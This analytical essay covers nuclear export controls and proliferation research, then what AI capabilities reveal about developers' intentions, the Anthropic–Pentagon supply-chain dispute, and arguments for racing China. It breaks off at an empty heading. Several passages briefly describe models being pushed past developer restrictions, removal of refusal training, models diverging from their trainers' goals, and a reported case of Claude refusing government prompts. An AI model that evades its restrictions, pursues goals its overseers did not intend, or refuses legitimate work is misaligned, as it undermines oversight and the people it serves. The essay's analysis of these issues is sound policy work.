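In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and neither supplier insisted on inspections. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960 and could make roughly ten kilograms of plutonium a year. India built its own plant to extract the plutonium, and on 18 May 1974 it detonated a nuclear device made with some of it under the Rajasthan desert.

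India maintained that it had kept its promise, because a nuclear explosion could be useful in mining or excavation. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried such explosions, so the claim was not absurd. But the same device could destroy a city, which is why the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear explosives of any kind. India had not signed the treaty. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach of the promise, and it ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

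Exporting countries then wrote rules that relied less on a customer's stated purpose. They began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their first published guidelines, in 1978, ruled out any explosive use and called for safeguards on exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. That year the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including any the customer had built itself. The group adopted that condition in 1992.

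The United States also intervened in particular sales. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology from abroad, and each sale was publicly justified as serving nuclear energy. According to Miller, the United States in every case either stopped the export, at least in part, or got the safeguards tightened.

### Counting agreements and counting reactors

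In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that civilian nuclear help generally makes weapons programmes more likely. He assembled more than 2,000 agreements in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced military threats. He reasoned that civilian help trains people and lowers the expected cost of a bomb, so leaders who would never have started from nothing may be tempted in a crisis. However, the same correlation could arise if governments that already wanted a bomb sought civilian help.

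Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries with nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. He left out research reactors like CIRUS, and agreements that never led to a power reactor. His data cover each country year by year from 1954 to 2000. A country counts as seeking weapons once it takes an important step towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on equipment with no other use. Miller compared each year's reactors with the next year's weapons decisions, to reduce the risk of counting power programmes that countries started because they already wanted the bomb.

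He tried two definitions of an energy programme. The table gives the share of country-years (one country observed for one year) in which a weapons programme began. The numbers of starts, in brackets, are calculated from his percentages.

| Definition of an energy programme | Countries with one | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% of 592 country-years (1 start) | 0.25% of 5,606 (14 starts) |
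| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% of 780 country-years (4 starts) | 0.20% of 5,418 (11 starts) |

Critics can point to the second row, where the annual rate is more than twice as high for countries with an energy programme. If those rates held for 30 years, about 14 per cent of these countries would seek a bomb, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The second definition also fits the traditional worry better, because staff training and foreign contracts begin years before a reactor produces electricity.

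Miller replies that countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, and so better able to attempt a bomb anyway. After he allows for income and industrial capacity, countries with an energy programme under the second definition have 40 per cent higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year, a difference that could easily be chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. In seven of the nine statistical models he reports, energy programmes are associated with slightly lower odds, and in none is the effect clearly different from zero. Even the unadjusted gap depends heavily on Iran, which began working on weapons while its power programme was dormant.

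All of this is based on 15 starts, and Miller partly acknowledges this limit when he says his tests have limited statistical power. A rough calculation from the raw counts in the second row gives a range of 0.8 to 8 for the true ratio. His data refute the idea that power stations usually lead to bombs, since 28 countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. But they don't rule out that a power programme doubles a small risk of a country pursuing weapons.

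Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also on Miller's list of countries that sought weapons without an energy programme. If they signed their agreements before seeking weapons, they support Fuhrmann's finding, but in Miller's data they count against a link between energy programmes and seeking weapons. India doesn't fit either approach well. It was building power reactors by the mid-1960s, so Miller counts it as having an energy programme, but the plutonium for its explosion came from a research reactor.

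### Why a power programme might hold a country back

Miller argues that reactors make a bomb politically harder to build, even if they make it technically easier, partly because other governments watch a nuclear power programme closely. He tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments when the country had power reactors built or under construction, and in 52 per cent when it had none.

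This is weaker support than it looks, because analysts also overestimated the programme in 48 per cent of the assessments of countries with reactors, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Assessments were accurate 37 per cent of the time for countries with reactors and 33 per cent for those without, so reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. Suspicion may be enough for Miller's argument, since it brings pressure whether or not it is justified. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with an energy programme sought weapons, and in 9 per cent of the years in which a country without one did so.

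Sanctions also do more harm to a country with a nuclear power programme. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. Taiwan started a power programme in the 1970s, shortly after it began working on weapons. At a meeting in 1977, most officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because reactors would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though both also feared losing American military protection.

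Sweden set up its nuclear power programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a bomb. But by the early 1960s its reactors depended on American heavy water, and its engineers had concluded that American enriched uranium would be a cheaper way to generate power. Each step made Sweden more dependent on the United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb.

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired weapons despite having energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests came first. South African leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb. The restraint Miller describes therefore works only while suppliers are willing to apply it, and it does little against a country that avoids power reactors. After Israel bombed its research reactor in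 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment, largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought the country would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s.

Miller's evidence also concerns weapons, not the ability to make them. Of the 21 countries that have had enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring a bomb, 15 had energy programmes. Miller accepts that this outcome is imperfect, but points out that such countries cannot start a nuclear war.

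### Why governments could agree to nuclear inspections

Vaynman and Volpe offer a general theory of when governments can limit a technology's military use without giving up its civilian use. They start from a problem in every arms control agreement, which is that inspectors have to see enough to catch a violation without seeing so much that they expose the inspected country's other secrets.

Inspectors need to see more when a technology has low distinguishability, meaning that an observer cannot easily tell military from civilian use. A technology is hard to distinguish if the two versions look alike, come from the same production process, appear in similar places and convert quickly from one to the other. Inspections are riskier for the inspected country when the technology has high integration, meaning that the country's armed forces and economy use it widely. An inspector in a drone factory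 may learn about many other weapons and products, whereas one in an enrichment plant learns mostly about enrichment.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970: no agreements on limiting the weapons |

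Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", and they expect artificial intelligence to fall there too. For technologies in this zone, governments need thorough inspections but consider them too great a security risk to allow. In the 1980s, for example, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that inspecting satellites could reveal too much about American forces.

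The military and peaceful uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while the larger space rockets stood on well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

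Peaceful and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart on all four counts, yet most countries accept inspections because they reveal little beyond nuclear technology. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, since it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

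Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 episodes in all. They judge that 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because they graded the episodes themselves and some of the predictions are loose. For example, they predict "modest" prospects for arms control when a technology has few uses but its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. They count both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful nuclear treaty of 1968 as strong support for that prediction.

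The failure of the 1946 talks raises another difficulty. Nuclear technology had few uses then too, yet American officers feared that inspections would leave no military installation secret. The kind of inspection explains the difference. Checking a declared plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, but inspectors looking for an undeclared one may need to search anywhere in the country. The theory is therefore better at explaining why governments let inspectors into their power stations than at explaining how anyone can rule out a secret centrifuge plant.

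### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

Undeclared plants are central to the current argument over Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with the kingdom, which plans to build two large power reactors. The agreement will clear congressional review on 13 December unless both chambers vote against it, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution to block it, but one sponsor said the House could not act in time (Jewish Insider, *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). After the review, the two governments must exchange letters before the agreement takes effect, and President Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first establish relations with Israel.

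Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment. The text does not authorise it now, but the two governments may agree to it in writing after a two-year joint study, as the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, explains. A plant using American technology could then enrich uranium to 5 per cent, or to 20 per cent after a second study. Going from 20 per cent to weapons grade takes only about a third of the work needed from 5 per cent. Even a plant limited to 5 per cent, if it were large enough to fuel both reactors, could in principle do the enrichment for about 60 implosion bombs a year.

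The agreement also omits the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger inspection rules that 144 countries have adopted since 1997. The IAEA drew it up after Iraq's secret programme showed that inspecting declared material was not enough. It allows inspectors to visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and to follow up signs of undeclared work. Instead, Saudi Arabia would accept short-notice inspections at sites where it cooperates with the United States. These could be effective at catching diversion from an American-supplied plant, but they apparently would not let inspectors look for a second plant elsewhere. Since 2011, the suppliers' guidelines have called for the protocol or an equivalent regional arrangement to be in force before anyone sells enrichment technology.

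Supporters answer that the safeguards are strong enough. According to The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, and Senator John Cornyn rejects any comparison with Iran. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations, but its leaders have said repeatedly that they would seek a bomb if Iran got one. Their future intentions therefore depend partly on Iran, and cannot be settled by studying the kingdom's present aims.

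Saudi Arabia has also long said that it could turn to China or Russia, The Straits Times reports in *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. This is the competition argument applied to exports. It is plausible for reactors, since Russian and Chinese companies have already bid for the work. It is weaker for enrichment, because neither country has supplied the kingdom with that technology, both belong to the suppliers' group, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. American terms may also influence what other countries demand. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement, may ask to revise that agreement if a neighbour gets looser terms.

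Miller's work supports part of the deal. In 2017 he advised the United States to sell more reactors and to stop insisting that customers publicly renounce enrichment, because they could buy from Russia instead. But he still wanted Washington to prevent the spread of enrichment by quieter means. An enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would weaken the dependence on foreign fuel that he credits with restraining Taiwan. Some reports describe an American-run plant closed to Saudi staff, which would preserve that dependence for as long as the Americans stayed in control, though the kingdom might seize the plant in a crisis.

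### What would settle the question

More years of data are unlikely to settle the statistical dispute. If an energy programme makes a country 2.5 times as likely to seek weapons, a study would need about 48 weapons programmes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Miller's data contain 15, the most recent of which Syria started in 2000.

Researchers could learn more from existing cases by analyzing Fuhrmann's agreements and Miller's reactors together, with dates, and by separating help with enrichment and reprocessing from reactor sales and general training. If the danger turns out to come mainly from enrichment and reprocessing, exporters can sell reactors, supply the fuel and take it back after use. But those precautions will not remove the risk if training scientists is enough to raise it. Cabinet papers like the record of the 1977 meeting in Taiwan could also show whether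 the fear of losing fuel changed decisions or only gave officials an excuse for decisions they had already made.

The most useful evidence of Saudi Arabia's intentions would be its response to an offer of reactors and guaranteed fuel, on condition that it adopt the Additional Protocol and not enrich uranium itself. A government that wanted only electricity would lose little by accepting. A refusal would show that it wanted something more, which could be a bomb but could also be its own fuel industry or equal treatment with Iran.

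## What AI capabilities reveal about their developers' intentions

Exporters could test Saudi Arabia's aims by offering it reactors and fuel, because a country can have nuclear electricity without enriching uranium itself. No similar offer could test an AI developer's aims, because the abilities that might worry an outsider, such as writing software, analysing large amounts of information and planning ahead, are the ones civilian customers pay for. Even a developer with innocent aims could not give them up and still have a product.

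### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, and Hatz found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. They also list differences, several of which make a developer's intentions harder to judge.

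Unlike an enrichment plant, which makes one product, AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI, so an outsider has to consider the aims of the company, its customers and its government. Foreign observers may not distinguish between these aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites evidence that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind to the power of the American state.

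AI is also digital, so someone can copy a trained model without anything going missing, whereas inspectors can detect the removal of uranium from a store by weighing what remains. Some researchers therefore propose tracking advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a few suppliers, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. But hidden chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and tracking them does nothing about a model that has already leaked.

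Nuclear inspectors can also treat the enrichment level itself as evidence of purpose. AI has no such scale. The closest thing is the amount of computation used to train a model, which an American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used to decide which models developers had to report. But computation is more like separative work than enrichment level, because it measures the effort that went into the model. A developer would use more of it to build either a better medical assistant or a better weapon. The order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences came closer to a test of purpose, because it took account of what the model had learned.

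### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone" of widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) applies their scheme to foundation models, large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey agrees that these models are highly integrated, but finds that their distinguishability depends on what the outsider examines.

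| What an outsider examines | Distinguishability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | The same methods serve any purpose, and developers keep the details secret |
| Training data | Low | General data reveals little, though data for specialised training reveals more |
| Computing power | Low to medium | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of power and cooling, whatever their purpose |
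| Software built on the model | Medium | A tool for commercial logistics can also manage military supplies |
| Military hardware that uses the model | High | Weapons are specialised, and outsiders can watch how armies test and deploy them |

The clearest signs of an AI developer's intentions come last, so they give little early warning. An enrichment plant can reveal something about a country's aims years before it has a bomb, but an outsider may learn little from an AI model until an army connects it to a weapon.

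The intentions behind a narrow system are easier to infer. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported a plan to deploy it in the Black Sea, since it would do little against Russian missiles and was plainly meant for Iran's. A foundation model that predicts the path of one kind of missile might do the same for another, so its owner would find it harder to show that the model's purpose was limited.

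Converting a civilian model to military use is also cheap, because fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of specialised data, costs far less than the original training. Hickey expected armies to rely mostly on older chips, because durability matters more than speed on the battlefield, and thought this might help outsiders tell military computing from civilian. That clue is weaker now that the American military uses versions of a leading commercial model.

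A general capability reveals little about its developer's intentions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign laboratory works mainly for its country's armed forces. If 95 per cent of such laboratories would build a general model, and 90 per cent of the others would too, learning that this one has built one raises the estimate only to 10.5 per cent. Suppose the laboratory then fine-tunes the model to spot the movements of a rival's missiles in satellite images, which 30 per cent of military laboratories would do but only 1 per cent of the others. The estimate rises to about 78 per cent.

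The capabilities of a general AI model are therefore almost no evidence of its developer's intentions, although an enrichment plant was evidence of its builder's. But if friendly and hostile developers would build the same model, the model can't clear anyone of suspicion either, so an outsider who was already worried has no reason to worry less.

### Choices that reveal more

A developer's choices about who may use a model, and for what, are better evidence of its intentions than the model's capabilities are. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, is weak evidence, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them and attackers need to find them to exploit them. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allowed defence users to carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions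 for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms for commercial customers were stricter, but the terms for defence users show that it was willing to help the American military attack computer systems.

Terms of use are evidence of what the developer wants, but customers may not follow them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on defence users and could not directly see how they used Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, has only a monitor that records risk scores, and Anthropic cannot see those scores. Hickey suggests restricting access in another way, by giving vetted researchers versions of a model with more dangerous abilities and withholding these versions from the public.

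Having the military as a customer hardly distinguishes one leading American AI developer from another, since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all received Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million. Secrecy is weaker evidence of military aims at an AI company than at a centrifuge plant, because a company with purely commercial aims also hides its methods from competitors. Published test results would be more informative. Outsiders can see how civilian models perform, but armies usually test theirs in secret, so Hickey proposes that governments share the less sensitive results of tests on military models.

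All of this evidence is limited because a company gives up almost nothing by publishing admirable terms. Its terms are much better evidence of its aims when keeping them means losing a customer.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but still wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI's abilities in mind.

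On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

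The Pentagon's demand is weak evidence that it planned mass surveillance, because a department with no such plan might still object to a private company deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Thayer (2026) raises this objection for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military cannot be sure of a critical system if the supplier controls its lawful uses.

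Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of its aims because it was expensive. The company stood to lose its Pentagon agreement and, according to evidence it gave the court, other contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A developer that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. But Anthropic refused only two uses, and business from customers who admired the refusal may have offset part of the loss.

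The designations led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government first argued that the company could tamper with Claude after the military installed it. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had talked of using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security.

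On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users wanted. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

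The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The Washington majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, even without a bad motive. The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements.

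The majority therefore accepted that a developer's ability to influence its model can be a security risk, whatever the developer intends. The ban on private uranium mines that Barnard and colleagues proposed in 1946 also applied regardless of motive, but a country with peaceful aims would have had little reason to break it. Every AI developer can influence its models because it trains them, so this ability can't be used to tell a dangerous supplier from a safe one.

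Katsas relied on Anthropic's willingness as well as its ability. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". An army has good reason to worry about that, but the evidence that it would happen was thin. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped it fix the problem.

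In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics contractor that refused to send employees into a war zone without protection. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The designation went further by barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

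### How a government might show restraint

It is harder for a government than for a company to convince others that it will use AI with restraint, because the stakes may be much higher. Patell and Guest consider a future in which the United States develops very powerful AI well before anyone else. Its rivals might fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for America to impose its will on them indefinitely, and might go to war to prevent it. Patell and Guest aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but the fear alone could be dangerous. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a lead to destroy them as independent states.

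A government can promise restraint whatever its aims, so better evidence of intent may come from costly signals, which are actions that an actor with different aims would be unwilling to take. One kind is a sunk cost, which a government incurs immediately and never recovers. Suppose avoiding war is worth 10 to a restrained government, while an aggressive one gains the same 10 plus another 50 from dominating its rivals later. Both would accept a sunk cost below 10, but only the aggressive government would accept one between 10 and 60, so no sunk cost can identify the restrained government.

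A government's promise is a better signal when the government would lose more by breaking it. Making the promise public helps to some extent, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that already dominated them. Patell and Guest therefore suggest an escrow. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. In the example above, an escrow worth 60 would make domination unprofitable.

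The paper identifies two problems that could defeat even this. In the power shift problem, powerful AI makes domination more rewarding. If the gain rose from 50 to 500, an escrow worth 60 would no longer deter anyone, and a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips back. In the type shift problem, the government's aims change. A president who sincerely promised restraint may leave office, or may find the promise less attractive once domination is within reach. This is Jervis's point that a government cannot bind its successors. Past behaviour is also a poor guide here, because nobody has ever held such power.

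A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making domination impossible. Developers might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that have them but refuse to use them against other countries, even if their own government orders it. Rivals would have to verify this and confirm that no secret system existed without the restriction. They would also have to worry about weapons that scientists had designed with the AI's help and could use without it. The restriction would have to persist when AI systems helped build their successors.

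The September ruling is an obstacle to this proposal. Patell and Guest published their paper the day before Hegseth met Amodei, and one of their ideas depends on models that refuse certain requests from the American government. Under the ruling, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that trains its models to refuse tasks the department considers lawful and necessary. The government could still ask for such refusals itself. That would also be a better signal to its rivals, since a restriction the government opposes is evidence of the company's aims, not Washington's.

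Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if America dominated it and 30 in a war that would certainly prevent this. It should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 30 per cent likely. If it is sure that America will gain a decisive advantage and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that America will use it, it should attack. But suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that America would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that America would use it. The overall chance of domination is 15 per cent, so the rival should wait. Modest measures might then be enough to keep the rival's estimate below 30 per cent, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models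 should behave.

### When the system has dispositions of its own

A government could make such a promise sincerely and still be unable to guarantee how its AI would behave. Making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved technical problem, as Patell and Guest point out, and users have often got models to do things their developers tried to prevent.

An AI model may have dispositions that nobody chose. Atomic energy has no close equivalent. Reactors have accidents, but a centrifuge has no tendency to pursue one goal over another, so its use depends on the people who control it. The parties in the California case agreed that models like Claude can respond in ways that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk is greater when a model acts with little human supervision.

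Developers try to shape these dispositions. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a set of principles that covers matters such as how to weigh helpfulness against avoiding harm. Judges at the May hearing in Washington doubted that anyone could rely on the result. In explaining why the Pentagon might distrust Claude, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But if Claude is that unpredictable, that is also a reason not to let it fire weapons without supervision, which was part of Anthropic's case for its restrictions.

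Proof of a developer's good intentions removes only part of the danger. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that people will misuse a system and an independent 3 per cent chance that it will do serious harm against everyone's wishes. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8 per cent. If the developer and its customers could be trusted completely, the chance would still be 3 per cent.

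Outsiders need evidence about the model itself. Hickey notes that researchers cannot yet learn enough by examining a model directly, so they have to test it, for example by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Each test covers only one version of the model, and anyone who obtains the trained model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Outsiders would therefore also need a way to check that the model in use is the one that passed.

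## Whether competition justifies building advanced AI

A developer can admit that nobody can yet guarantee how its models will behave and still argue that it has to build them, because others will build similar ones anyway. People make this argument about both countries and companies.

The version about countries holds that the United States must lead in AI so that China does not. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote two of its best-known advocates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants AI development to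 slow down but still rejects a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump's version is "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

The argument about companies resembles the advice given to George, Williams's chemist, to take the weapons job before someone keener does. According to *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, Amodei said flatly in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless. But Amodei argues that a careful company can change how its competitors behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices persuaded them to join Anthropic. He says the "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

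There is some evidence that a leading company's example influences its competitors. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for being first, and nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic.

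### What the argument for racing assumes

The argument that the United States should race China to build advanced AI needs at least four premises. Advanced AI must be able to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, China must be seeking that advantage, racing must secure it for the United States, and the winner must keep control of the system. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that people usually debate whether to race and pay less attention to the assumptions behind racing. Mateusz identifies two more premises, that American dominance would be good and that racing would still be America's best choice after its rivals react.

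Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance, provided the ones before it hold, should give all four together only a 24 per cent chance of being true. The argument could still hold, because even a modest chance of Chinese domination might justify a great deal. Frisch and Peierls reasoned the same way about a German bomb. But the United States would suffer the downsides of racing even if the premises were false.

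AI would have to be very powerful for the first premise to hold. Mateusz points out that the United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. To dominate China, it would also have to overcome Chinese nuclear weapons. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. An AI system might still help design another way to disable them, so this point casts doubt on the premise but doesn't disprove it.

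Arbel and Tokson also argue that the race has no finish line. The space race had one, the Moon landing, but a country with the best AI this year has to defend its lead next year. To win for good, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want that should say so.

Knowledge also leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb was feasible. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says three of these developers collected more than 16 million exchanges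 with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technological leads last. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have had few producers for decades because making them takes enormous investment and skills that can't be learned from a paper. A lead in AI might also last if AI systems took over the work of improving AI (recursive self-improvement). In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this process. Four months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

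The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length matters. If AI's capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a country six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. In both cases the rival will reach the leader's current level in six months, but the leader could do far more in that time if capability doubles monthly.

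There is less evidence for the second premise, that China is seeking a decisive advantage. In early 2025 Mateusz found that the Communist Party had not stated a clear view on such technology and seemed mostly interested in specific applications of AI. A commission advising the U.S. Congress had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but according to a journalist Mateusz cites, it offered no evidence that China had the same aim. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newer sign, a plan announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

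A company's plans may differ from its government's, and either may want to lead an industry without wanting to dominate the world. The argument for competing could still work without that ambition, because if a Chinese company reached a decisive advantage while pursuing profit, its government might take over the company, whatever the government had planned before. The United States therefore needs to know whether China would build a system capable of giving it that advantage if America held back. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat.

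### How far ahead the United States is

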